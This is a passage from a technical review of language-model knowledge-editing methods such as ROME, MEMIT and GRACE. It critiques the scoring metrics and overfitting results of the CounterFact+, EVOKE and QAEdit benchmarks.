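| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |

Editing does not cause all of the drop. The unedited GPT-J loses 20 points, probably because language models tend to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the text. The fair comparison is therefore between edited and unedited models on the same prompts. On the original prompts, ROME scores 4 points below the unedited GPT-J and MEMIT scores 1 point below. When the statement comes first, these gaps grow to 30 and 23 points, while the gap for capped fine-tuning grows only from 4 to 9.

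The ranking also reverses when the statement comes first. MEMIT has the best neighbourhood score of the three methods on the original prompts, but capped fine-tuning has the best score with the statement added. However, capped fine-tuning transferred to fewer than half of the paraphrases in the 2022 experiments.

Because the added statement contains both the subject and the new answer, a failure could mean either that "Gazi University" now triggers "Glasgow" everywhere or that the edit has strengthened the model's tendency to repeat "Glasgow" once the word has appeared. A sentence that names the university but no city would distinguish the two. The Louvre example suggests the first explanation, but it is an illustration and not part of the benchmark.

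Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also changed the score. NS and NM look only at the probabilities of "Ankara" and "Glasgow", and an edit can disturb other words. After the Louvre edit, for example, the model also gave a higher score to "Vatican". They therefore compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unedited model's distribution $P_0$ and the edited model's distribution $P$ over the whole vocabulary $W$:

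$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w \in W} P_0(w) \log \frac{P_0(w)}{P(w)}.$$

Suppose that after "AnadoluJet's headquarters are in", the unedited model gives "Ankara" 30%, "Glasgow" 1%, "Edinburgh" 1% and all other words together 68%. After the edit, "Ankara" and "Glasgow" stay the same, "Edinburgh" rises to 41%, and the other words shrink in proportion to 28%. NS and NM do not change at all, even though "Edinburgh" is now the most probable answer. The divergence is

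$$0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{0.41} + 0.68 \log \frac{0.68}{0.28} \approx 0.57.$$

When the statement came first, the divergence on GPT-J was about 5 times as large as on the original prompts for ROME, 11 times as large for MEMIT and 1.6 times as large for capped fine-tuning. This agrees with the neighbourhood scores. The measure compares each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompt, so the general tendency to repeat a recent answer largely cancels out.

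The absolute values in the paper need more caution. For ROME on GPT-J with the statement first, the paper reports a divergence of 0.000018, which is impossible under the formula. On these prompts, the average margin of the true answer over the false one is 0.11 for the unedited model and −0.12 for the edited one. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound on the divergence for a given change in probabilities. For this shift of 0.23, the average divergence must be at least $2 \times 0.115^2 \approx 0.026$, over a thousand times the printed value. The code probably divided the sum by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000, which would make the real figure about 0.9. Comparisons between methods on one model are unaffected, because the divisor is the same.

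Neither version of the neighbourhood test measures abilities other than recalling facts, so an edited model with higher specificity can be worse at other tasks. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to an OLMo-2 model while varying the text from which MEMIT estimates what to preserve. With Wikipedia text, specificity was 48.1% and the edited model solved 35.2% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. With a sample of the model's own pretraining data, specificity was slightly lower, at 45.5%, but the model solved 48.5% of the problems.

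### One name for several formulas

The ROME paper uses "efficacy" for two different scores. On zsRE, the new answer must be the model's most probable one, whereas on CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old answer. Later papers often report both scores under the same heading in one table.

The difference matters most when editing has badly damaged a model. If the model's predictions have become essentially random, it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one about half the time, so efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact are all near 50%. Under the stricter rule, efficacy falls to roughly zero. Lyu and colleagues report this kind of gap after 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3.2-3B, with efficacy of 76.0% on CounterFact and 0.0% on zsRE. The two benchmarks also cover different facts, but that could hardly explain the whole gap.

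After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the CounterFact scores in the same paper look even more like coin tosses.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 47.6 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| GRACE | 7.8 | 10.2 | 89.2 |
| EvoEdit | 98.3 | 91.2 | 63.9 |

GRACE seems to have left the model nearly unchanged, and its edits mostly failed. In a separate run, ROME and MEMIT had already ruined Llama-3-8B's performance on general language tasks within the first 800 edits. Yet the original overall score, computed from these figures, is about 50 for both ROME and MEMIT and about 13 for GRACE. A method that breaks the model can have middling efficacy on CounterFact, higher than that of a method whose edits mostly fail.

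Kwon and colleagues give the most direct measure of how much the scoring formula matters, because they report two sets of scores for the same edits. The first set uses ROME's abbreviations, with an ES of 96.1% and a PS of 83.1%. The second lists efficacy as 83.0% and generalisation as 44.3%. The first set very likely compares two probabilities, and the second applies a stricter rule, such as matching the most probable word. If so, the edits carry over to most paraphrases under the first rule but fail on most of them under the second. The 39-point gap between the two paraphrase scores is larger than many of the differences between methods that papers present as progress.

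The meaning of "specificity" also varies. On CounterFact it is usually a comparison of two probabilities, and on zsRE it is the accuracy of the edited model's answers to unrelated questions. Cai and colleagues' unedited model scored 41.6% on zsRE, and a rival editing method raised this to 49.9%. They point out that such a gain does not prove that the method better preserves the model's knowledge, since the score counts answers that were wrong before the edit and are now right.

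The two papers also calculate overall scores differently. Meng and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of its parts is low, while Cai and colleagues use an ordinary average. The two versions of MEND in the 2022 results both have an ordinary average of 67.5, but their harmonic means are 57.9 and 14.9. The version trained on CounterFact has the lower harmonic mean because it gave the wrong answer on almost all neighbourhood prompts.

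Efficacy or generalisation scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. Comparisons within one table are safer, though tables can contain mistakes too. Lyu and colleagues' figures for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and on Qwen2.5-7B agree to the second decimal in all eight columns, so one row is probably a copying error. The later QAEdit benchmark scores the answers a model writes instead of comparing two probabilities.

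When a paper does not state its formula, readers can often infer it from the unedited model's scores. If the scores compare two probabilities, efficacy and specificity before editing should add up to roughly 100%, because efficacy is the share of facts for which the model rates the false answer as more probable, and specificity is the share for which it rates the true answer as more probable. On CounterFact they add up to 100.3% for GPT-2 XL, 99.3% for GPT-J and 96.3% for the model that Cai and colleagues edited. If the scores measure accuracy on true facts, as on zsRE, the two should be about equal, and they are, at 22.2% and 24.2% for GPT-2 XL and 36.9% and 41.6% for Cai and colleagues' model. Lyu and colleagues' main table can't be checked this way because it has no row for the unedited models.

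## EVOKE: measuring when the edited answer appears where it should not

EVOKE, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes the questions about the edited subject that CounterFact lacks. Their standard example changes "Microsoft is founded by Bill Gates" to "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs". Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the edited model may then answer "Steve Jobs". A false belief about Jobs's education would not explain this answer, because it names a person rather than a college. More likely, the model has learned to produce his name after certain words.

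### Six tasks for one edit

| Task | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Paraphrase | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College |
| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |
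| Subject specificity | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 |
| Relation specificity | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |

Efficacy and paraphrase are recall tasks, which check that the edit worked. The other four are overfitting tasks, in which the edit target is never the right answer. Subject specificity tests whether the model links "Microsoft" to "Steve Jobs", and relation specificity tests whether it links "founder" to "Steve Jobs". Multi-hop questions contain both the subject and the relation but ask for something further along the chain. Prefix distraction puts the new fact before an unrelated question, as CounterFact+ does.

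The multi-hop questions build on CounterFactPlus, a dataset from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) whose questions require the model to combine the edited fact with another fact. CounterFactPlus is separate from CounterFact+, the similarly named specificity test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to add the answers that were right before the edit. They also reworded questions that hinted at the type of answer, because an unedited model could sometimes guess the new answer from the hint.

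EVOKE has 1,489 edits, all of which insert false facts. The tasks differ in size, with 10,310 prompts each for relation specificity and prefix distraction, 822 for multi-hop reasoning and 458 for subject specificity. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts, a main part with 1,031 edits and a second part with the 458 edits for subject specificity. A method's paraphrase score and its same-subject score therefore come from different edits.

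### Direct probability and the Editing Overfit Score

Let $o^*$ be the edit target, $a$ the correct answer to prompt $x$ after the edit, and $a_0$ the answer that was correct before it. With averages over all prompts in a task, three of EVOKE's measures are

$$\mathrm{DP} = \mathbb{E}\,[P(o^* \mid x)],$$

$$\mathrm{EOS} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\{P(a \mid x) > P(o^* \mid x)\},$$

$$\mathrm{AMS} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\{P(a \mid x) > P(a_0 \mid x)\}.$$

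Direct probability (DP) is the average probability of the edit target. The Editing Overfit Score (EOS) is the share of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit target. The Answer Modify Score (AMS) compares the correct answer with the old one. In the recall tasks, the correct answer is the edit target, so AMS uses the same rule as CounterFact's efficacy and paraphrase scores.

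Suppose the edited model answers the university question with "Steve Jobs" at 40%, "Reed College" at 10% and "Harvard" at 4%. The prompt contributes 40% to the direct probability. It fails under EOS because "Reed College" is less likely than "Steve Jobs", but passes under AMS because "Reed College" is more likely than "Harvard".

A higher EOS is better, although its name suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as the proportion of cases in which the model overfits, and they call "elevated" scores a sign of overfitting. But their formula counts the cases in which the model ranks the correct answer above the edit target, and their results tables mark higher values as better. In their 2026 follow-up, Ye and colleagues avoid the confusion by reporting an overfit rate, the share of cases in which the edit target ranks higher.

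Even a perfect EOS would not show that the model can use the new fact. Unedited GPT-J scores 94.16% on the multi-hop questions while giving the correct new answers an average probability of only 5.20%. It scores well because, without the edit, it is unlikely to answer a question about a university with a person's name. An edit that fails completely would therefore also get an excellent score, so EOS means little without the recall scores.

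### Why ROME's edits follow the subject

The table shows results for GPT-J in percent. The last four columns give the average probability of the edit target on questions where it is wrong.

| Method | Paraphrases passed | Multi-hop | Same subject | Same relation | New fact as prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.47 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 4.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.73 | 42.51 | unclear | 56.46 | 77.43 |
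| Capped fine-tuning | 45.44 | 3.28 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 7.05 |
| MEND | 54.17 | 3.94 | 12.09 | 13.33 | 36.31 |
| ROME | 99.27 | 41.03 | 54.15 | 2.51 | 26.13 |
| MEMIT | 95.23 | 25.80 | 33.45 | 0.95 | 18.30 |

ROME passes 99.27% of the paraphrase prompts, but it also raises the edit target's probability from 0.27% to 41.03% on multi-hop questions and from 0.63% to 54.15% on other questions about the same subject. Its EOS on those same-subject questions is 6.77%, meaning the correct answer is more probable than the edit target on 31 of 458. The edit target's probability is only 2.51% on questions that keep the relation but change the subject.

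ROME's update formula explains most of this pattern. For any key $k$ that reaches the edited layer, the new matrix returns

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $k_*$ is the key for "Microsoft", $v_*$ is the value that produces "Steve Jobs", and $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Every key receives the same added vector, multiplied by $s(k)$. For $k_*$ itself, $s(k)$ is 1.

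GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the relation that follows "Microsoft" cannot affect the key at that word. The key is therefore the same in "Microsoft is founded by" and "Microsoft is headquartered in", and both receive the full change. Words before the subject can alter the key, but ROME's random prefixes allow for this. The key for "Amazon" is quite different, and if its $s(k)$ were 0.05, it would receive only 5% of the change.

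CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts miss the problem because they replace the subject, and ROME's update is smallest when the subject changes. Paraphrases keep the subject and so receive almost the full update. The design that gives ROME its high paraphrase score therefore also causes most of its errors about the subject. In *Everything is Editable* (2024), moving ROME's edit from the subject to the last token of the question reduced accuracy on paraphrased questions from 68.4% to 23.6%.

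Later layers could in principle still use the words after "Microsoft" to decide whether the added vector matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, investigated why this happens so little, using 100 edits each on GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. Early in the search for $v_*$, the loss had large gradients both at the end of the subject and at the end of the relation, so the model could have used either to produce the new answer. The researchers then corrupted the prompt with noise and restored one internal activation at a time to see how much each contributed to the answer. After editing, the subject's contribution had grown far more than the relation's. They call the result a shortcut, in which

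$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s).$$

In their method, the optimiser first finds a hidden state that leads to the new answer, at the end of the relation, then fits the subject's vector to reproduce that state. They report better "relation specificity", meaning that other facts about the same subject survive, which EVOKE calls subject specificity. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, trace the damage to the subject's representation, which encodes many attributes at once, and propose separating the attributes related to the edit from the rest.

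Other tests on GPT-J show the same weakness. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues measured how often an edit changes a correct answer that should have stayed the same, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit to their team. The rate was 65.9% for ROME and averaged 64.7% over five methods. The data come from RippleEdits, which also supplied EVOKE's same-subject questions, so this is not independent confirmation.

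### Fine-tuning, MEND and limits on the size of an edit

Fine-tuning and MEND overfit differently. They learn from the whole edit prompt without singling out the subject, so they also link the edit target to the relation. On same-relation questions, the edit target reaches 56.46% after fine-tuning and 13.33% after MEND. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts would therefore catch their errors much more easily than ROME's.

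The paper's same-subject figures for fine-tuned GPT-J look like misprints. The printed EOS is 61.5%, but no whole number of successes out of 458 rounds to that. On Llama-2-7B, where the figures are plausible, fine-tuning lowered EOS from 97.38% to 46.07% on same-subject questions and from 82.92% to 18.83% on same-relation questions, which ask about other subjects. ROME lowered same-subject EOS about as much, to 45.63%, but same-relation EOS only to 81.11%.

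MEND's low multi-hop figure of 3.94% is less impressive than it seems, because MEND passed only 54.17% of the paraphrases. Capped fine-tuning has the same weakness. The cap limits how much the edit changes the model, but not what the edit teaches it. Zhang and colleagues varied the cap to see whether any value gave a good edit without overfitting. Loosening it raised efficacy and paraphrase success but also increased overfitting, which was severe by the time paraphrase success became satisfactory.

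They also tested whether making many edits at once with MEMIT would reduce overfitting, as a larger training set usually does. Larger batches changed the results only marginally, slightly lowering scores on paraphrases and most overfitting tasks. This is probably because each of a thousand edits adds a different fact, still stated only once. For example, learning who founded one company gives the model no evidence about how to use a fact about who founded another.

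Spreading each edit over more layers of GPT-J worked somewhat better, raising EOS while slightly lowering paraphrase success. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why MEMIT overfits less than ROME, which changes one layer. But on Llama-2-7B, MEMIT overfits more, giving the edit target a probability of 39.09% on same-subject questions, compared with 21.82% for ROME. In all three models they tested, the method that passed more paraphrases also overfitted more, so the strength of the edit may matter more than the number of layers.

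### Learn the Inference

An unedited model can often use new information in its prompt, and Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), relies on this ability. They give the unedited model the sentence "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the edit prompt, and record how it processes the text. They then edit the model so that it processes the edit prompt in a similar way without the extra sentence.

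In ROME, LTI changes only the search for $v_*$. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new fact}}.$$

The subject term compares the two models' representations of "Microsoft" at a layer above the edit (layer 15 in GPT-J). The output term compares their probabilities for the next word. Both terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The new-fact term is ROME's usual loss, which raises the probability of "Steve Jobs". Removing the output term gave results close to plain ROME's, while removing the subject term gave results better than ROME's but worse than the full loss's.

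| Measure on GPT-J (%) | No edit | ROME | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases passed | 15.47 | 99.27 | 96.27 |
| Multi-hop, probability of edit target | 0.27 | 41.03 | 11.12 |
| Multi-hop, probability of correct answer | 5.20 | 17.96 | 17.17 |
| Multi-hop, EOS | 94.16 | 34.91 | 69.83 |
| Same subject, probability of edit target | 0.63 | 54.15 | 10.18 |
| Same subject, EOS | 80.35 | 6.77 | 28.38 |

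LTI greatly reduced the probability of the edit target where it was the wrong answer, but it also lowered paraphrase success by 3 points with ROME on GPT-J, and by 2.6 to 5.1 points across the two editing methods and three models. Same-subject EOS improved fourfold but remained far below the unedited model's 80.35%.

The multi-hop results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues argue that overfitting suppresses correct answers, so reducing it should help the model reach them. But while LTI took about 30 points of probability away from the edit target, the correct answer's average probability also fell slightly, from 17.96% to 17.17%, as it did in the other five combinations of model and method. Most of the freed probability went to answers other than the correct one and the old one. The multi-hop EOS therefore doubled because there were fewer wrong mentions of the edit target, not because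 the model reasoned better.

### Later results on EVOKE

A simpler change may work better than LTI. Most locate-then-edit methods have inherited a learning rate of 0.5 for finding the subject's new vector, and they shrink the vector if it grows too long. Ye and colleagues found that this rate pushes the vector far outside the range of ordinary representations, and that shrinking it does not bring it fully back. They lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT with this change beat MEMIT with LTI on every EVOKE measure they compared. If they chose the rate by its EVOKE scores, the lead over LTI may be slightly inflated. Still, a good part of the overfitting attributed to locate-then-edit methods may come from the old default learning rate.

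*REACT* proposes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the hidden states when a classifier predicts that the edit applies. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an EOS of 92.28% on multi-hop questions and 98.15% on same-subject questions, compared with 75.06% and 21.40% for MEMIT. Here too, the method with much less overfitting did not give the best answers, since MEMIT gave the correct multi-hop answer a higher average probability (42.42% against 30.87%).

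EOS can make a method look better than it is, as Zhong and colleagues' results for GRACE show. GRACE scored 93.31% on multi-hop questions and 93.01% on same-subject questions, but it passed only 1.02% of CounterFact's reworded prompts. Its edits hardly ever applied outside the exact edit prompt, so they had little chance to overfit in EVOKE's sense. GRACE also gave the correct answer to same-subject questions an average probability of 56.14%, compared with 30.02% for REACT. If GRACE left the model almost unchanged on these questions, REACT roughly halved the probability of the correct answer while achieving a better EOS. EOS doesn't measure this loss because it compares the correct answer only with the edit target.

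Researchers still use EVOKE, but not always its same-subject questions, which reveal ROME's main weakness. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses the first 1,000 records of the main part, which doesn't contain those questions.

### Failed multi-hop questions: overfitting or weak reasoning?

An edited model may fail the university question because it has tied "Steve Jobs" to the wording of the edit, or because it cannot combine two facts in a single step. Testing the unedited model on the same questions partly separates these explanations, because it learned that Bill Gates founded Microsoft in its original training and no edit could have caused its errors. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for the average probability of the right answer, in percent.

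| Model | Old answer, before editing | New answer, after ROME | New answer, after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7.87 | 11.76 | 11.92 |
| GPT-J | 12.61 | 17.96 | 18.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.79 | 24.98 | 22.29 |

In all three models, the edited version gives the new answer at least as much probability as the unedited version gave the old one. The new answers may be easier to guess, since the unedited models already gave them 4% to 9% probability. Even so, the low probability of correct answers after editing seems to come mainly from the models' weak ability to combine facts. Overfitting is a separate problem that makes the models confident in a wrong answer. Fixing only the overfitting is therefore unlikely to improve the reasoning much, which agrees with the results for LTI.

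The layers in which a method stores the edit could also matter. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) proposes editing shallow layers with an ordinary prompt, then deeper layers with a two-hop prompt. The second edit is for questions in which the edited fact is the later step, such as "Who founded the company that makes Windows?" The model must first infer "Microsoft", and may do so only after the edited shallow layers. This is less likely to cause failures in EVOKE, because its multi-hop examples name the edited subject.

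Ye and colleagues tested newer models under conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked edited chat models the multi-hop questions without instructing them to reason step by step. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored how well each response used the new fact to reach its answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings on 100 responses. The chat scores in the table run from 0 to 100. The overfit rates are the percentages of same-subject questions on which the edited model gives the edit target a higher probability than the right answer, as in the earlier tests.

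| Model | Chat score, no edit | Chat score, ROME | Same-subject overfit rate, no edit | Same-subject overfit rate, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 12.88 | 96.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 2.18 | 57.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 2.40 | 50.87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 6.33 | 67.25 |

The edited models used the new fact surprisingly often. Qwen3.5-9B earned full marks on 56.7% of the questions after ROME edits and zero on 24.2%, with few scores in between. In one example, a MEMIT edit changed the model's location for the German railway station Wanne-Eickel to Switzerland. The model correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages but also invented a canton for the station.

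The older test requires the final answer at once, but a chat model can write out the intermediate step. In 81.3% of its correct responses, the ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B gave the first fact and then the second. Once the model has written that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, it only has to recall where Jobs studied. This supports the view that weak single-step reasoning causes many of the failures in EVOKE.

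Ye and colleagues also conclude that multi-hop performance depends strongly on the base model's ability, but their evidence for this is weaker. They list the four models in increasing order of capability, but Llama-3.1-8B generally does better than Mistral-7B on standard benchmarks. The scores after fine-tuning do not rise steadily in that order either (33.0, 17.8, 16.6 and 49.6). After ROME edits, the half-billion-parameter model is only 16 points behind Qwen3.5-9B, although it should be much worse at combining facts. The scoring rubric gives partial credit for mentioning the new fact without completing the second step, which may have helped the smaller model.

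Good chat scores don't rule out overfitting to the subject either. A model that has only a crude link from "Microsoft" to "Steve Jobs" can still answer the university question with Reed College, because that link is the intermediate step the question needs. The fault would do harm when a user asks who runs Microsoft today or where its headquarters are. Ye and colleagues tested same-subject questions only by comparing probabilities, and ROME's edit target was still the more probable answer more than half the time on every model. Asking the edited models those questions in chat and scoring their written answers would show how often users would see the error.

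## QAEdit: scoring edits as ordinary question answering

Users of an edited model see only the text it writes, but most tests of editing don't score that text. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored the same edits both the way editing papers usually do and the way researchers score ordinary question answering. The success rate was less than half as high under the second method. Only part of the drop comes from edits that depend on the wording of the prompt.

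QAEdit has 19,249 questions: 3,610 from Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), 11,313 from TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and 4,326 from SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions collected by OpenAI). One record has the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the edit target "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and identified the subject, which methods such as ROME need. The specificity question is a random one from zsRE, so QAEdit is as unlikely as zsRE to reveal a crude link from Grete Stern to Horacio Coppola.

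Unlike CounterFact, whose edits insert false facts, QAEdit tests edits that correct a model's real mistakes. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715. They edited Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The six methods were MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and FT-M, a version of fine-tuning that trains on every token of the answer. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8B, so there were 17 combinations of method and model.

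### Four differences in scoring

Yang and colleagues call the usual procedure "synthetic evaluation" and their own WILD, for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding".

| Part of the test | Synthetic evaluation | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the bare question | the question with a task instruction before it |
| Generation | teacher forcing | the model continues from its own words |
| Cut-off | at the length of the correct answer | at a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
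| Metric | share of tokens that match the correct answer | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer right or wrong |

Teacher forcing was originally a training technique. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have generated different ones. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes its use in testing, where the evaluator joins the question and the correct answer into one input and the model makes a prediction for every position in a single pass.

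Let $x$ be the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the correct answer. The two procedures predict token $i$ as

$$\hat{y}_i^{\text{forced}} = \arg\max_w p(w \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad \hat{y}_i^{\text{free}} = \arg\max_w p(w \mid x, \hat{y}_{<i}^{\text{free}}).$$

Suppose a model is edited to answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each word of the name is one token. The edit fails, and the model still begins its answer with "Albert".

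| Token | Teacher forcing: answer so far | Prediction | Free generation: answer so far | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Albert | (nothing) | Albert |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Albert Einstein | won |

Under teacher forcing, two of the three tokens match, so the failed edit scores 67%, compared with zero in free generation. The model would have given a user the wrong physicist, but the test replaced its wrong first word with the right one, which made the rest of the name easy to predict.

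But teacher forcing can't give a wrong answer a perfect score. If every forced prediction is right, free generation produces the same tokens, because the model continues from the same text at each step. The inflation therefore comes from combining teacher forcing with partial credit. This edit would fail under both procedures if all three tokens had to match.

### The same edits under both scores

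The table gives averages over the 17 combinations, in percent.

| Benchmark | Efficacy, synthetic | Efficacy, WILD | Generalisation, synthetic | Generalisation, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

On QAEdit, efficacy falls from 95.6% to 38.9% and generalisation from 77.9% to 35.1%. The older benchmarks also show large drops, so the new questions are not the main cause.

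On QAEdit, generalisation is 17.7 points below efficacy in the synthetic scores but only 3.8 points below it in the WILD scores. Paraphrases seem to matter less under WILD, but its efficacy score is partly a test of generalisation because WILD puts an instruction before the original question. A method that works only on the exact edit prompt therefore fails both the efficacy and the generalisation tests.

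WILD sometimes gives higher scores. On CounterFact paraphrases, ROME's score on Llama-3-8B rises from 42.2% to 49.1% under WILD. One possible reason is that the model writes a few words before the new answer, which a judge accepts but a token-by-token comparison does not.

Yang and colleagues also compared the settings separately, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. Their results can be arranged in rows, starting with synthetic evaluation and changing one setting at a time. All scores are efficacy percentages.

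| Setting changed | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (synthetic evaluation) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Let the model generate freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

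With 3,000 questions, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.9 points, so nearly all these drops are too large to be due to chance. ROME's score drops most in the last row, which concerns stopping. GRACE's score is already close to zero before that row.

### What one added instruction does

The instruction puts "Please answer the question:" first, marks the question with "Q:" and ends the prompt with "A:", leaving the question's wording unchanged. Under teacher forcing, this lowers GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's falls only from 98.5% to 93.0%. An unedited Llama-3-8B usually does better with such an instruction.

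However, teacher forcing hides much of the effect. The next table shows the same comparison with free generation and a judge. The generated text is still cut at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model writes after that point can't affect the result.

| Method | Teacher forcing, bare question | Teacher forcing, with instruction | Free and judged, bare question | Free and judged, with instruction |
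|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 75.1 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 88.6 | 70.7 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 70.0 | 48.2 |

The last two columns are probably the best measure of edit overfitting in these experiments. GRACE drops from 99.2% to 0.3%, or about nine questions in 3,000. FT-M loses 25 points instead of 6. For FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE, some of the loss may occur because the model words its answer differently. If the instruction leads a model to write "The prize went to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", cutting the text after a few tokens removes the name.

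### How GRACE misses its own edits

The way GRACE looks up edits explains its result. An edit applies only when a prompt's activation falls within the radius of a stored key, and Hartvigsen and colleagues insert the stored value only at the prompt's last token.

The last token is a question mark in the bare question and the colon after "A" when the instruction is included. Its activation also reflects the words before it, but a different token in a different format can easily produce an activation outside the radius. GRACE then does not apply the edit.

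Rewording the question has the same effect. With Llama-3-8B, GRACE scores 100.0% on CounterFact's edit prompts and 0.8% on their paraphrases, even under synthetic evaluation. Wang and colleagues also found poor generalisation, and suggested that a single token's activation may be a bad measure of similar meaning in models that process text from left to right.

On QAEdit, GRACE's synthetic paraphrase score is much higher, at 36.6%, but this is probably partial credit, because the unedited model can often finish a name once the test has supplied its beginning. Wang and colleagues' results on zsRE fit this explanation. After a single edit to Llama-2-7B, GRACE scored 36% on paraphrases, the same as the unedited model. CounterFact's answers are often a single token in Llama-3-8B's large vocabulary, so there are no later tokens to earn credit. Llama-2 and Mistral have smaller vocabularies that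 split more answers into several tokens, and GRACE scores about 11% with them.

In the WILD evaluation on QAEdit, GRACE scores 8.0% to 10.3% on paraphrases but only 1.2% to 1.8% on the original questions. An edit is unlikely to work better on a paraphrase than on its own question, so the unedited model could probably already answer some of the paraphrases. The researchers had selected questions that the model answered wrongly in their original wording, but it may have answered some of them correctly when they were reworded. If so, a score of about 10% on QAEdit paraphrases is not evidence that the edits generalise.

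A larger radius might make some of GRACE's failed edits work, but Yang and colleagues report only one set of GRACE scores for each model, so their results don't show how much it would help. The type of model could matter too. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments on a small T5 model, GRACE needed only 137 keys for 1,000 zsRE edits, so many keys must have served several prompts.

ROME's edit is less sensitive to the instruction because it applies at the subject's name, which appears in both versions of the prompt. Its random prefixes also prepare it for unfamiliar text before the question, and Wang and colleagues train WISE's edits with similar passages. GRACE stores a key for one exact prompt, which protects unrelated answers and gives it 100% specificity on QAEdit with every model.

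### Text after a correct answer

Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of both GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong information that the models write after a correct answer. This fits WISE, whose score with the instruction falls from 48.2% to 10.8% when the model decides where to stop, but not GRACE, which had already fallen to 0.3% with the instruction before any extra text counted. Extra text lowers GRACE's score substantially only on the bare question, from 99.2% to 30.1%.

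The paper also describes the efficacy and generalisation of both methods under WILD as below 5%. This understates WISE's efficacy, which reaches 21.6% on QAEdit and 52.1% on CounterFact with Llama-2-7B-chat.

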